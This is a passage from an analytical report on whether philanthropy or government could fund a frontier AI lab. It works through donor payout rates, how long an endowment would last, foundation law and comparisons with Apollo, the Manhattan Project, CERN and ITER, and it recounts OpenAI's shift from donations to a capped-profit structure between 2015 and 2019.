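A mixed estimate would apply a suitable rate to each pool. It could assume that the founders give 1.5 per cent of their total holdings each year, the OpenAI Foundation pays out 5 per cent, and the employees' shares and the company's match go into donor-advised funds that pay out 20 per cent. Together they would give about $25 billion in the first year, many times what they gave in 2026. That would just cover the bill, but only if all of it went to the same lab.

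A follower's computing would cost $1 billion to $2 billion a year, or 3 to 5 per cent of the giving Ransohoff expects. If these donors gave at Reich's rate instead, the same lab would need between about a fifth and a half of everything they gave, which would be hard to get with so many other charities seeking donations. The rate of giving therefore matters a good deal for a follower, but a lab that keeps pace with the leaders would struggle at either rate.

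### How long the money would last

A permanent endowment with a 5 per cent payout rate would need $480 billion to pay $24 billion a year. That is more than Ransohoff's whole $370 billion, and more than the $430 billion in the table above. At 10 per cent, $240 billion would be enough, but the fund would run out in about fourteen years if its investments earned 5 per cent after inflation.

Donors could instead spend everything. Leaving investment returns aside, $370 billion would pay $24 billion a year for about fifteen years. With researchers' pay and other expenses included, the yearly cost rises to between $30 billion and $35 billion, and the money would last eleven or twelve years.

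Those figures assume that the bill stays the same, which has not happened at any leading lab. The table below shows what happens if it grows. The 70 per cent row uses the rate at which the big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending, and the last row uses the recent growth of Anthropic's spending on computing. The follower's bill starts at $2 billion a year, the upper end of its range.

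| Yearly growth in cost | Leading lab with $370 billion | Follower with $370 billion | Follower with $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 185 years | 20 years |
| 70 per cent | 4.6 years | 9.1 years | 5.1 years |
| Doubling | 4.0 years | 7.5 years | 4.3 years |
| Quadrupling | 2.7 years | 4.4 years | 2.9 years |

When costs double each year, a fund nine times as large supports the follower for only about three more years. At that rate of cost growth, investment returns of 5 per cent a year would make $370 billion last only a couple of months longer. If the leading lab's costs stayed flat, the same returns would make it last about thirty years instead of fifteen.

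Fourfold growth cannot last, but even if growth slowed to 70 per cent a year, the entire fortune would keep a lab at the frontier for less than five years. That might be enough for a donor who expects the most dangerous period to be over by then, but not for an institution that has to plan for decades.

A single large donor could fund a follower, at least at first. A permanent endowment with a 5 per cent annual payout would need $20 billion to $40 billion to cover costs of $1 billion to $2 billion a year. At a 10 per cent payout, half as much would cover the same costs. The OpenAI Foundation could set up the permanent endowment with 12 to 24 per cent of its assets. Anthropic's founders have pledged about $17 billion each on average, so two or three of them would have to combine their pledges. But if the follower's costs grew by 70 per cent a year, $40 billion would last only about five years.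 Its donors would have to keep adding money or let the lab fall further behind.

### Turning shares into money a lab can spend

Chip suppliers and employees expect to be paid in cash, and most of Anthropic's charitable wealth cannot yet be converted to cash. When a company first sells shares to the public, its insiders usually agree not to sell theirs for a while. Canelakes reported that this lockup lasts up to 180 days for most of Anthropic's shareholders, until mid-May 2027, though it could end earlier after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell some of their shares.

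Raising $24 billion a year for a single lab's research computing would also require selling about 274 million shares annually at $87.64 each. That is more than a quarter of the 980 million shares Anthropic sold in its record share sale. Buyers could probably absorb gradual sales, but the lab could not count on a fixed sum in dollars.

The OpenAI Foundation valued its stake in OpenAI at $167 billion while the company was still privately held. That figure is an estimate, and no one had offered to buy the whole stake at that price. Foundations can sell private shares, and OpenAI has arranged sales for employees, but selling tens of billions of dollars' worth would need willing investors and the company's cooperation.

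The prospectus calls the pledges by Anthropic's founders "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intend, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Earlier promises also give some reason for doubt, since critics of the Giving Pledge point out that most of its signatories have not yet followed through, as Fore (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*.

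Founders often hold on to shares because selling or donating them usually means losing votes. That reason is weaker for Anthropic's founders, who vote through a special controlling share owned by a joint company. Each founder remains a member of that company while keeping at least 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they held when Anthropic went public. Sataua calculated that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still help decide how to vote the controlling share. The pledge therefore doesn't require the founders to give up control of Anthropic.

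Employees' gifts may become irrevocable sooner, but they can also sit idle in donor-advised funds. Donors cannot take shares back from these funds, and the law sets no deadline for granting them to a working charity. Reich called the funds a scandal, partly because the firms that manage them earn fees on money that stays put. Berger was less worried, because the average fund pays out about 20 per cent a year. Reich answered that some accounts still pay out nothing for decades. A lab seeking employees' money would have to persuade hundreds of busy people individually.

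### What US law requires of foundations

American law divides charities into public charities, which normally draw support from many people or from government, and private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. A private foundation must distribute at least about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, and may spend everything it has. Grants to a nonprofit lab count towards the minimum, and loans to companies or investments in them can also count if their main purpose is charitable and not profit.

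*A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (Vota, 2026) considers three AI fortunes, which together would have to pay out about $17 billion a year if the 5 per cent rule applied to all of them. It does not currently apply to the largest, the OpenAI Foundation, which is still a public charity, although Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation. The foundation would then have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year on assets of $167 billion, more than 200 times what it gave in 2025. This would cover about a third of the leading lab's bill, or the bills of several follower labs.

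A private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors and managers, also generally may not hold more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares between them. If a gift takes them over the limit, the foundation usually has five years to sell the excess. The same rule applies to donor-advised funds.

If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation, its stake of about 26 per cent might exceed the rule's limit, depending on how regulators counted the votes. It would then have to sell some shares or qualify for an exception. The rule also counts insiders' votes, so if Anthropic's founders keep theirs, their own foundations can hold less of its stock. Both effects push foundations towards selling AI shares, which would help a lab that needs cash.

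The limit would make it difficult for a private foundation to own a profit-making lab. An exception, with strict conditions, covers companies that a foundation owns completely and that give all their profits to charity. A nonprofit lab avoids the difficulty because nobody owns shares in it. But if nearly all its money came from one donor, the lab itself might count as a private foundation and have to follow the rules for one. It therefore has legal as well as financial reasons to look for several donors.

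So the law allows donors to pay for a frontier lab and mainly affects how they organise the payments. The larger obstacle is that they may not want to fund one.

### Competition from other causes

These donors have many other uses for their money, some of which save lives in ways that are easier to measure. Berger compared Ransohoff's figure with the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, which were also about $40 billion a year. Replacing that aid could take all of the new giving. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series of articles on global health and poverty, argues that those fields alone could use $50 billion a year effectively. One proposal is to develop and distribute new vaccines for diseases that mostly affect poor countries.

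The holders have many different plans for their money. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI. Anthropic has suggested that its Public Benefit Fund might support nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. Its largest announced gifts outside the fund include $200 million for research on AI and the labour market and $150 million for a programme that places young workers at nonprofits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote mostly about the concentration of wealth when he defended the founders' pledge.

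A frontier lab competing for philanthropic money could spend a large donation faster than most charities. Ransohoff worries that there are too few good organisations to take so much new money, and Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic capital well is hard. Most charities would need years to hire enough people to use an extra billion dollars, while a lab can quickly spend that much on computing if chips are available. That makes a lab convenient for donors who want to give quickly, but it doesn't show that the money would do more good there than in vaccines.

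Donors' views of commercial labs may matter more than any of this. The OpenAI Foundation controls a company that sells AI, and most of the foundation's wealth depends on that company's success. Anthropic's founders built a business because they believed that selling models would help them make AI safe. A lab without customers would have to convince these donors that their money could now do more for safety outside the companies it came from.

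## How government research budgets and past megaprojects compare with that bill

Governments can raise far more money than donors can. The United States has twice spent tens of billions of today's dollars a year on a single research project, first on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and later on the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. The science projects that people more often suggest as models for a public AI laboratory cost much less. They include the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA; the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva; and ITER, a fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France.

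### Five projects in 2026 dollars

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, including facilities, salaries and overhead, according to the Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The society, which promotes space exploration, converts this to $309 billion in 2025 dollars with a NASA index of aerospace costs. US consumer prices rose 3.7 per cent in the twelve months to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). Adjusting for that rise brings Apollo's cost to about $320 billion in 2026 dollars. Using consumer prices for the whole period would give a figure closer to $270 billion, because aerospace costs have risen faster than consumer prices.

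The other totals start from figures collected in *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (Giudice, 2011). Consumer prices have risen by about half since 2011, so his $27 billion for the Manhattan Project becomes about $40 billion. Giudice, a physicist at CERN, warns that such comparisons are rough because each project counts its costs differently. For example, the collider's figure includes the 6.51 billion Swiss francs that CERN spent, but not the cost of running the machine or what outside universities paid towards its detectors.

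The Manhattan Project's most expensive year was 1944, when the US Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. That is about $915 million for the year, or $17 billion in today's dollars. Apollo received $3.0 billion in 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That is $37 billion in today's dollars, or about $50 billion with a proportionate share of facilities and overhead.

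The research service dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts it in 1944, which better fits the Army's daily spending. The table gives yearly averages for the other three projects.

| Project | Total cost | Yearly cost | Duration | Share of the payers' economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | $320 billion | $37 billion to $50 billion at its peak | 14 years, 1960–1973 | 0.4% at its peak |
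| Manhattan Project | $40 billion | $17 billion at its peak | 5 years, 1942–1946 | 0.4% at its peak |
| Human Genome Project | $6 billion | $0.4 billion on average | 14 years, 1990–2003 | Below 0.01% |
| Large Hadron Collider | $10 billion | $0.7 billion on average | 14 years, from approval in 1994 to first beam in 2008 | Below 0.01% |
| ITER, as estimated in 2010 | $27 billion | $2.7 billion on average | 10 years planned, 2008–2017; still under construction | Below 0.01% |
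| One leading lab's research, late 2026 | No fixed total | $24 billion for computing; $30 billion to $35 billion in all | Open-ended | About 0.1% |

A leading lab already spends more on research computing in a year than the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, after adjusting for inflation. But the American economy is far larger than it was in 1944. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculated that the project's peak share of the economy would be about $122 billion a year today. The lab's research computing bill is a fifth of that. As a share of the economy, the Manhattan Project and Apollo were each roughly four times as large as the lab's whole research operation.

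That gap could close quickly. Even if growth in the lab's computing bill slowed to 70 per cent a year, the bill would reach about $118 billion by the end of 2029. The lab's research computing would then take up nearly as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did.

The AI industry as a whole passed that level some time ago. Its capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI puts that at about 3 per cent of US output, more than seven times the peak share of either project. At that rate, the industry spends the equivalent of Apollo's total cost about every four months.

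Adjusting Apollo's cost only for inflation understates its scale, because the country is now much richer. Dreier estimated in *Project Apollo 1960* that a programme taking the same share of the 2020 economy would have cost $655 billion. The economy has since grown by nearly half in cash terms, so the equivalent is now more than $900 billion, close to one year of the AI industry's capital spending.

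However, much of the industry's spending is unrelated to frontier research. Epoch estimated that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Companies also expect to earn this money back, which NASA never expected of its Moon program.

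A leading frontier lab spends enough on research computing to pay for the whole Human Genome Project in three months and the Large Hadron Collider in five. At that rate, it would match ITER's 2010 cost estimate in a little over a year.

The cost of a follower lab is much closer to what governments have paid for before. European countries have jointly funded CERN since 1954, and its member states now contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.5 billion. That is within the $1 billion to $2 billion that a follower would need for computing.

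### Large budgets that did not last

Apollo's one goal was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back. Its spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and fell as the work moved from development to flights. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA reported that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no more money for it. The Planetary Society credits much of the programme's success to early funding, when the hardest engineering problems needed solving.

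A safety lab can't promise its funders that kind of ending. Each generation of models has cost more than the last, and a lab that made one generation safe would have to begin again with the next. A government that approved such a lab expecting costs to peak after a few years would probably be disappointed.

The Manhattan Project also had a single goal, but it cost about fifteen times its original estimate. When it was approved in 1942, it was expected to cost $148 million over three years, and it ended up costing $2.2 billion over five. The overrun did not stop it, partly because hardly anyone outside the project knew. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. A peacetime lab would have to explain an overrun of that size every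 year.

The Congressional Research Service compared these two projects with the energy research that the US government funded after the oil crises of the 1970s. Funding for that research peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP and 0.5 per cent of federal spending. A lab's research operation, at $30 billion to $35 billion, would take about the same shares today, since the federal government now spends around $7 trillion a year. The energy programme is therefore a better guide than Apollo to whether the money would last.

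Federal energy research is not an encouraging precedent. Funding averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, then fell steadily through the 1980s as oil became cheaper. By 2008 it was about $3 billion. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the lack of a single goal. The government wanted energy from a variety of sources, at a price the market would pay, with less harm to the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Private companies also had to want the results, whereas the government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket.

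AI safety resembles energy research in some of these ways. Researchers disagree about which dangers matter most and what would count as solving them, and a public lab's methods would protect people only if companies adopted them. But cheap oil removed much of the political reason for energy research, and nothing similar seems likely to stop people worrying about AI while its abilities are still growing.

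### What happened when a private rival appeared

The Human Genome Project had a clear end point. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and the project would end when researchers had read nearly all of them. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American effort, estimates that the cost of sequencing one genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 some twenty years later. Because the amount of DNA was fixed, each improvement in the machines brought the end nearer. AI chips also provide more computing per dollar than they used to, but the leading labs have used the savings to train larger models and run more experiments, so their bills have gone up.

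In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome within three years using private money. The publicly funded Human Genome Project responded by setting earlier deadlines. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in 2003, two years earlier than first planned.

Celera expected to spend about $300 million, a tenth of the cost of the public Human Genome Project, so the project's ability to keep up with Celera is weak evidence that public research can keep up with business. In AI, private companies have most of the money, and a public lab that moved its deadline forward after each of their announcements would be joining their race.

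### Why CERN's budget is steady and ITER's is not

Hoos and Irgens, who help run a European network of AI laboratories that campaigns for a "CERN for AI", attribute CERN's long life partly to its founding treaty, which binds member states to pay. The laboratory can therefore plan decades ahead without depending on the next election. It accepts only public money, which protects its decisions from private interests.

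CERN's budget is steady, so it has to spread the cost of a large machine over many years. It put the Large Hadron Collider in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier accelerator, and the collider has been in use since 2008. Nobody else has built a more powerful one, so CERN loses little by waiting.

An AI lab that waited as long would find its equipment obsolete. The investors who financed chips for Anthropic leased them for only five years. A public lab would have to replace its chips several times during the working life of one particle accelerator, and a flat budget would buy a shrinking share of the world's computing. CERN's funding arrangements could pay for a follower lab's first year but have never had to support costs that grow by 70 per cent a year.

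An AI lab's facilities should be easier to build than the Large Hadron Collider, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. A data centre holds thousands of copies of the same few machines, so its owners can start with some and add more later. Chatham House still expects a new institute to need time, money and a reliable supply of scarce chips.

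ITER shows how badly a joint project can go when its machine is one of a kind and its members want to build the parts themselves:

- **2006:** The partners signed the agreement to build the reactor, expecting to spend about €5 billion and start it in 2016.
- **2010:** The estimate used by Giudice had reached $17.9 billion, for construction lasting until 2017.
- **2016:** The project moved the start date to 2025 and added several billion euros to the cost.
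- **2022:** Engineers found defects in sections of the reactor vessel and cracks in the pipes that cool its heat shields, and had to take some of the work apart.
- **2024:** ITER's management proposed starting research in 2034 and using full fusion fuel in 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion.

Even ITER's present total cost is in dispute. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the cost of construction at $65 billion, while ITER's management stood by a figure of about $22 billion. The total is hard to calculate because the partners contribute mostly components, and each values its own differently.

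These payments in kind let every partner give contracts to its own industry, which helped win political support. They also meant that factories in different countries made sections of the same vessel that had to fit together. If one factory was late, the others had to wait. The machine was also the first of its kind, so some delay was likely under any arrangement.

An AI lab could avoid the worst of this by collecting cash from its members and buying standard chips. The members might still insist on data centres, jobs and contracts at home. Separate sites would cause fewer problems than badly fitting vessel parts, but would make it harder to train one very large model, which needs many chips working closely together.

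Public administrators may also object to how frontier labs do research. Giudice cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who blamed the Space Shuttle's troubles on officials who chose one design early because they considered work on alternatives wasteful. Dyson thought some waste was necessary because nobody can tell which design is best without trying several. An auditor might likewise see waste in the nine tenths of OpenAI's 2024 research spending that did not go to final training runs.

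### What governments pay for now

The US government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, roughly half of it on defence. A leading lab's research computing would take about 12 per cent of the total. That computing bill is nearly three times the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities. The foundation received $8.75 billion after the White House had asked Congress to cut its budget to $3.9 billion.

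Scientists in other fields might fear that a public AI lab would take their funding. Giudice thinks such fears are reasonable in principle but sees little sign of them coming true. According to Giudice, large and small projects have tended to gain and lose funding together, and the fields that opposed the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator, gained nothing after Congress cancelled it in 1993. But the collider's estimated cost had reached $11.8 billion in total, and a lab costing twice that every year would put much more strain on a research budget.

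Current government AI programmes are small compared with a leading lab's spending. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on them. The following month, the department announced about $320 million of investment, enough for five days of a leading lab's research computing. It also signed agreements with AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the programme partly relies on the commercial labs.

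The National AI Research Resource is meant to give American academics computing time that their universities can't afford. A task force set up by Congress recommended in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year. That would pay for a fifth to two fifths of a follower's computing, if nobody else used the resource. The National Science Foundation has run a much smaller pilot since January 2024, with companies donating some of the computing.

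The largest plan is European. Xinhua reported that in November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. Private investors are supposed to provide much of the money. If the equipment lasted five years, the plan would cost €6 billion a year before electricity and staff. That is a little over a quarter of what a leading lab spends on research computing, and many companies and researchers would share the seven sites.

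Von der Leyen described her plans in 2025 as a "CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens reject the description because the gigafactories are a series of supercomputers, not a research centre with its own scientists. They have a stake in this because their network wants governments to pay for such a centre. But the difference is real, and it affects how much of this money could replace a lab's commercial revenue.

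Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. The government then set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. Britain plans to spend more than £1 billion to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Both governments are spending mostly on equipment for other people's research.

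The Manhattan Project spent much more on factories than on the laboratory that designed the bomb. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that 73 per cent of the money went on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off purchases, and 27 per cent on operations. Oak Ridge, which mainly enriched uranium, took 63 per cent of the total, while Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, took 4 per cent. The gigafactories would give Europe computing capacity, which is roughly equivalent to Oak Ridge, but no laboratory like Los Alamos to use it.

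A government that owned its data centres would save the rent that frontier labs pay to cloud companies. It would still have to pay for electricity, repairs and new chips every few years, none of which a one-off construction grant covers. It would also have to pay researchers. Anthropic is spending more than $6 billion a year on research, excluding computing, over two thirds of the National Science Foundation's budget.

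## How OpenAI went from donations to investors, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI relied on donations for a little over three years before it began taking investors' money in March 2019. People who think philanthropy can't pay for frontier AI usually cite this history. Most of it is documented in OpenAI's announcements, its tax filings, and emails it published during a lawsuit by Elon Musk, its largest early donor. OpenAI chose and partly redacted the emails to defend itself, so they probably give the version of events most favorable to it.

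### A billion dollars promised, $130 million received

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced in *Introducing OpenAI* that its funders had committed $1 billion. The funders included Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services. The new nonprofit expected to spend "a tiny fraction" of the money in its first few years.

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). Musk told them by email to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

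OpenAI received about 13 per cent of the $1 billion it had been pledged. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax filings, shows contributions of $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019. OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, so he supplied about a third.

Some of the early money was borrowed. When OpenAI applied for tax-exempt status in 2016, its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI's 2016 contributions include $3.8 million that it valued as a loan balance, which suggests a lender forgave a debt.

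Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which breaks down the filing for 2018, and its page for 2016 show how the lab's costs changed.

| Year | Donations | Total spending | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $7.1 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $15.8 million | Less than $12.9 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $15.4 million | $30.6 million |

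Spending on cloud computing rose thirteenfold in two years, while spending on pay roughly doubled. Computing's share of the budget grew from about a fifth to three fifths. Donations in 2018 nearly matched OpenAI's spending of $51.5 million only because they included $20 million from a pledge made in 2017. Without it, OpenAI received about $30 million that year. Donors gave another $33.6 million in 2019, when most of the staff moved to a new company and the nonprofit's spending fell to $3.3 million.

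### What the founders expected advanced AI to cost

In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and needed far more computing than it had planned for. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, explained the problem to Musk in a June email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. A big cluster of chips had once let a company run many experiments at once, but not finish one very large experiment quickly, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to link hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

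A month later Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had 600 graphics chips and needed 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for the equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run it over the following year. He also thought the staff should grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially, but he believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, could ultimately be built with "less than $10B in hardware".

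Sutskever thought this might take six to eight years. Ten billion dollars over that period averages $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion a year, with most of it falling in the later years.

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than anyone thought a nonprofit could raise. But according to the July email, the new chips would cost at most $18 million over the next year, less than the $33.2 million donors gave in 2017. The founders started looking for investors before their costs had outgrown donations, because of what they expected to spend in the 2020s.

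They were right that costs would rise sharply, and even Sutskever's estimate was far too low if the aim was to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2025 alone reportedly exceeded his estimate.

### The quarrel over control

By mid-July 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. On 21 July, Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become an AI research and hardware company in 2018, and later turn into a government project at an unspecified date.

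The founders could not agree on who would control the company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares. In September he proposed appointing four board members himself and giving the other founders three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to about 16 people and his influence to fall to a quarter.

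Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk on 20 September that his plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" of AGI, and that they doubted he would give it up later. Musk replied nine minutes later that they should either start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool providing free funding for their startup.

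Musk donated every quarter until he suspended his donations in 2017. Altman later testified that the suspension left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The tax filing supports this. At the end of 2017, OpenAI had $6.8 million in cash and savings, less than three months' spending at that year's rate, and owed $3.0 million to its officers or directors. Hoffman provided money for salaries and running costs.

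In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought the remedy could be either a major increase in donations, along with a stronger board, or a major expansion of AI research at Tesla, his car company. OpenAI says that merging with Tesla would have given it a $1 billion budget right away, but that its staff did not want to work there. The founders had also considered selling a new digital currency, which Musk refused to support.

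Musk left the board in February 2018. On 26 December he told the remaining founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Altman had written to Musk nine days earlier that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. But OpenAI's tax filing shows about $19 million in cash and savings at the end of that month, enough for four to five months at its 2018 rate of spending. Altman must have been counting on money that had not yet arrived, perhaps including some from the investors OpenAI was about to announce.

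### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, which may pay its investors only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. OpenAI said it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it (OpenAI 2019, *OpenAI LP*).

The nonprofit created a limited partnership called OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff. Investors and employees became limited partners, who could share in the profits but did not run the business. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership through a separate entity, the general partner. All investors and employees had to agree that the partnership's duty to its published charter came before their financial interests.

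Other rules limited the influence of money on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about paying profits to investors or employees.

OpenAI agreed in advance with each limited partner on a cap on returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they invested, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Any profit above an investor's cap would go to the nonprofit.

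TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before reaching the cap. If the investor's share of the profits came to $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. The cap would therefore matter only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history.

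OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit and, in its operating agreement, advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, quotes the agreement in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an interview with Rob Wiblin. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first to invest, so some of the money still came from philanthropy.

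Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, nearly eight times what donors had given in four years. It put the money into an operating company beneath the partnership. Chan Loui says Microsoft's return was also capped at 100 times its investment. If so, that first billion could have earned Microsoft $100 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit.

Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling its technology. Brockman wrote in the announcement of the deal (OpenAI, 2019) that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead. Licence fees are also commercial revenue, and OpenAI now had an investor that expected to sell OpenAI's technology. Four months before the deal, OpenAI had said it was focusing exclusively on developing new technology,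 not on commercial products. It released a product of its own, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

### Whether donors could have paid

Donors had enough money to cover what OpenAI needed in 2018. OpenAI tried to raise $100 million that year but raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a college of computing the same year. His gift was nearly seven times what OpenAI spent in 2018.

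The larger sums in Sutskever's forecast were also small compared with total giving. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025. Even if they gave only half that in 2018, $1.5 billion a year would have been about 0.5 per cent of the total. Musk's "billions per year" might have needed 1 per cent, which is a large share for one laboratory, but donors had enough money to provide it.

OpenAI had few donors willing to give on that scale. Besides Musk and Hoffman, its major donors included the video game executive Gabe Newell, Amazon Web Services, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk about talks with wealthy people whom he and Sutskever had persuaded that AGI might arrive within ten years. Brockman said they had an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments".

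These people believed in the project and had money, but they would put in more if they might get it back. A donation to OpenAI competed with their other charitable giving, while an investment could come out of the rest of their fortunes. OpenAI was also a difficult charity to give to by then, because its founders were already discussing whether to turn it into a company.

The quarrel with Musk made this weakness urgent. If he had kept his promise to cover whatever other donors did not, OpenAI would have had about $900 million more to spend from the start of 2019. Its spending had grown by 80 per cent in 2018. If spending had then doubled every year, the money would have lasted until early 2022.

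That would have been long enough to produce important research. OpenAI spent $4.6 million training GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If this was a tenth of the full research cost, as final training runs were at OpenAI in 2024, GPT-3 cost about $46 million in total, which is about what donors were already giving each year.

But the promise would not have covered OpenAI's later spending. If spending had kept doubling, OpenAI would have needed more than $800 million in 2022 and $1.6 billion in 2023. Musk was willing to continue funding OpenAI only if it remained a nonprofit and its founders promised to stay, and by the end of 2018 he believed that even hundreds of millions of dollars would be wasted on OpenAI.

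The need to compete on pay gave OpenAI another reason to seek investors. In 2015, nine of the ten researchers Brockman approached agreed to join, although Google or Microsoft would have paid them far more. OpenAI still paid some of them well, including $1.9 million to Sutskever in 2016, about a sixth of the nonprofit's spending that year. But by January 2018, Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp".

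Donors could have paid for higher salaries. Doubling everyone's pay in 2018 would have cost another $15 million, half of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing. Growth would have cost more, because Brockman wanted 900 staff by the end of 2020. At the 2018 average of about $136,000 each, they would have cost $123 million a year. That average is probably too low, because some employees worked for only part of the year. But no salary from a charity could match shares that might multiply in value many times, and OpenAI listed "startup-like equity" for employees among its reasons for creating the capped-profit company.

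In a September 2017 email to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions during the negotiations. They offered in the same email to give up their equity. In January 2018, Brockman still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, so the founders' interest in making money explains at most part of the move to investors.

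The shortage of willing donors probably mattered most. It left OpenAI vulnerable when Musk withdrew, and it would have worsened as costs rose, even without the quarrel. Wiblin argued in his interview with Chan Loui that OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had accepted only donations, and she agreed. That is a reasonable judgement about the 2020s, when frontier AI cost more than OpenAI's donors had ever offered, but a much weaker one about 2018, when a few more donors as wealthy as Hoffman or Musk could have closed the funding gap.

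### The end of the caps

OpenAI reportedly changed its rules in 2023 so that the cap on investors' profits would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, which notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten.

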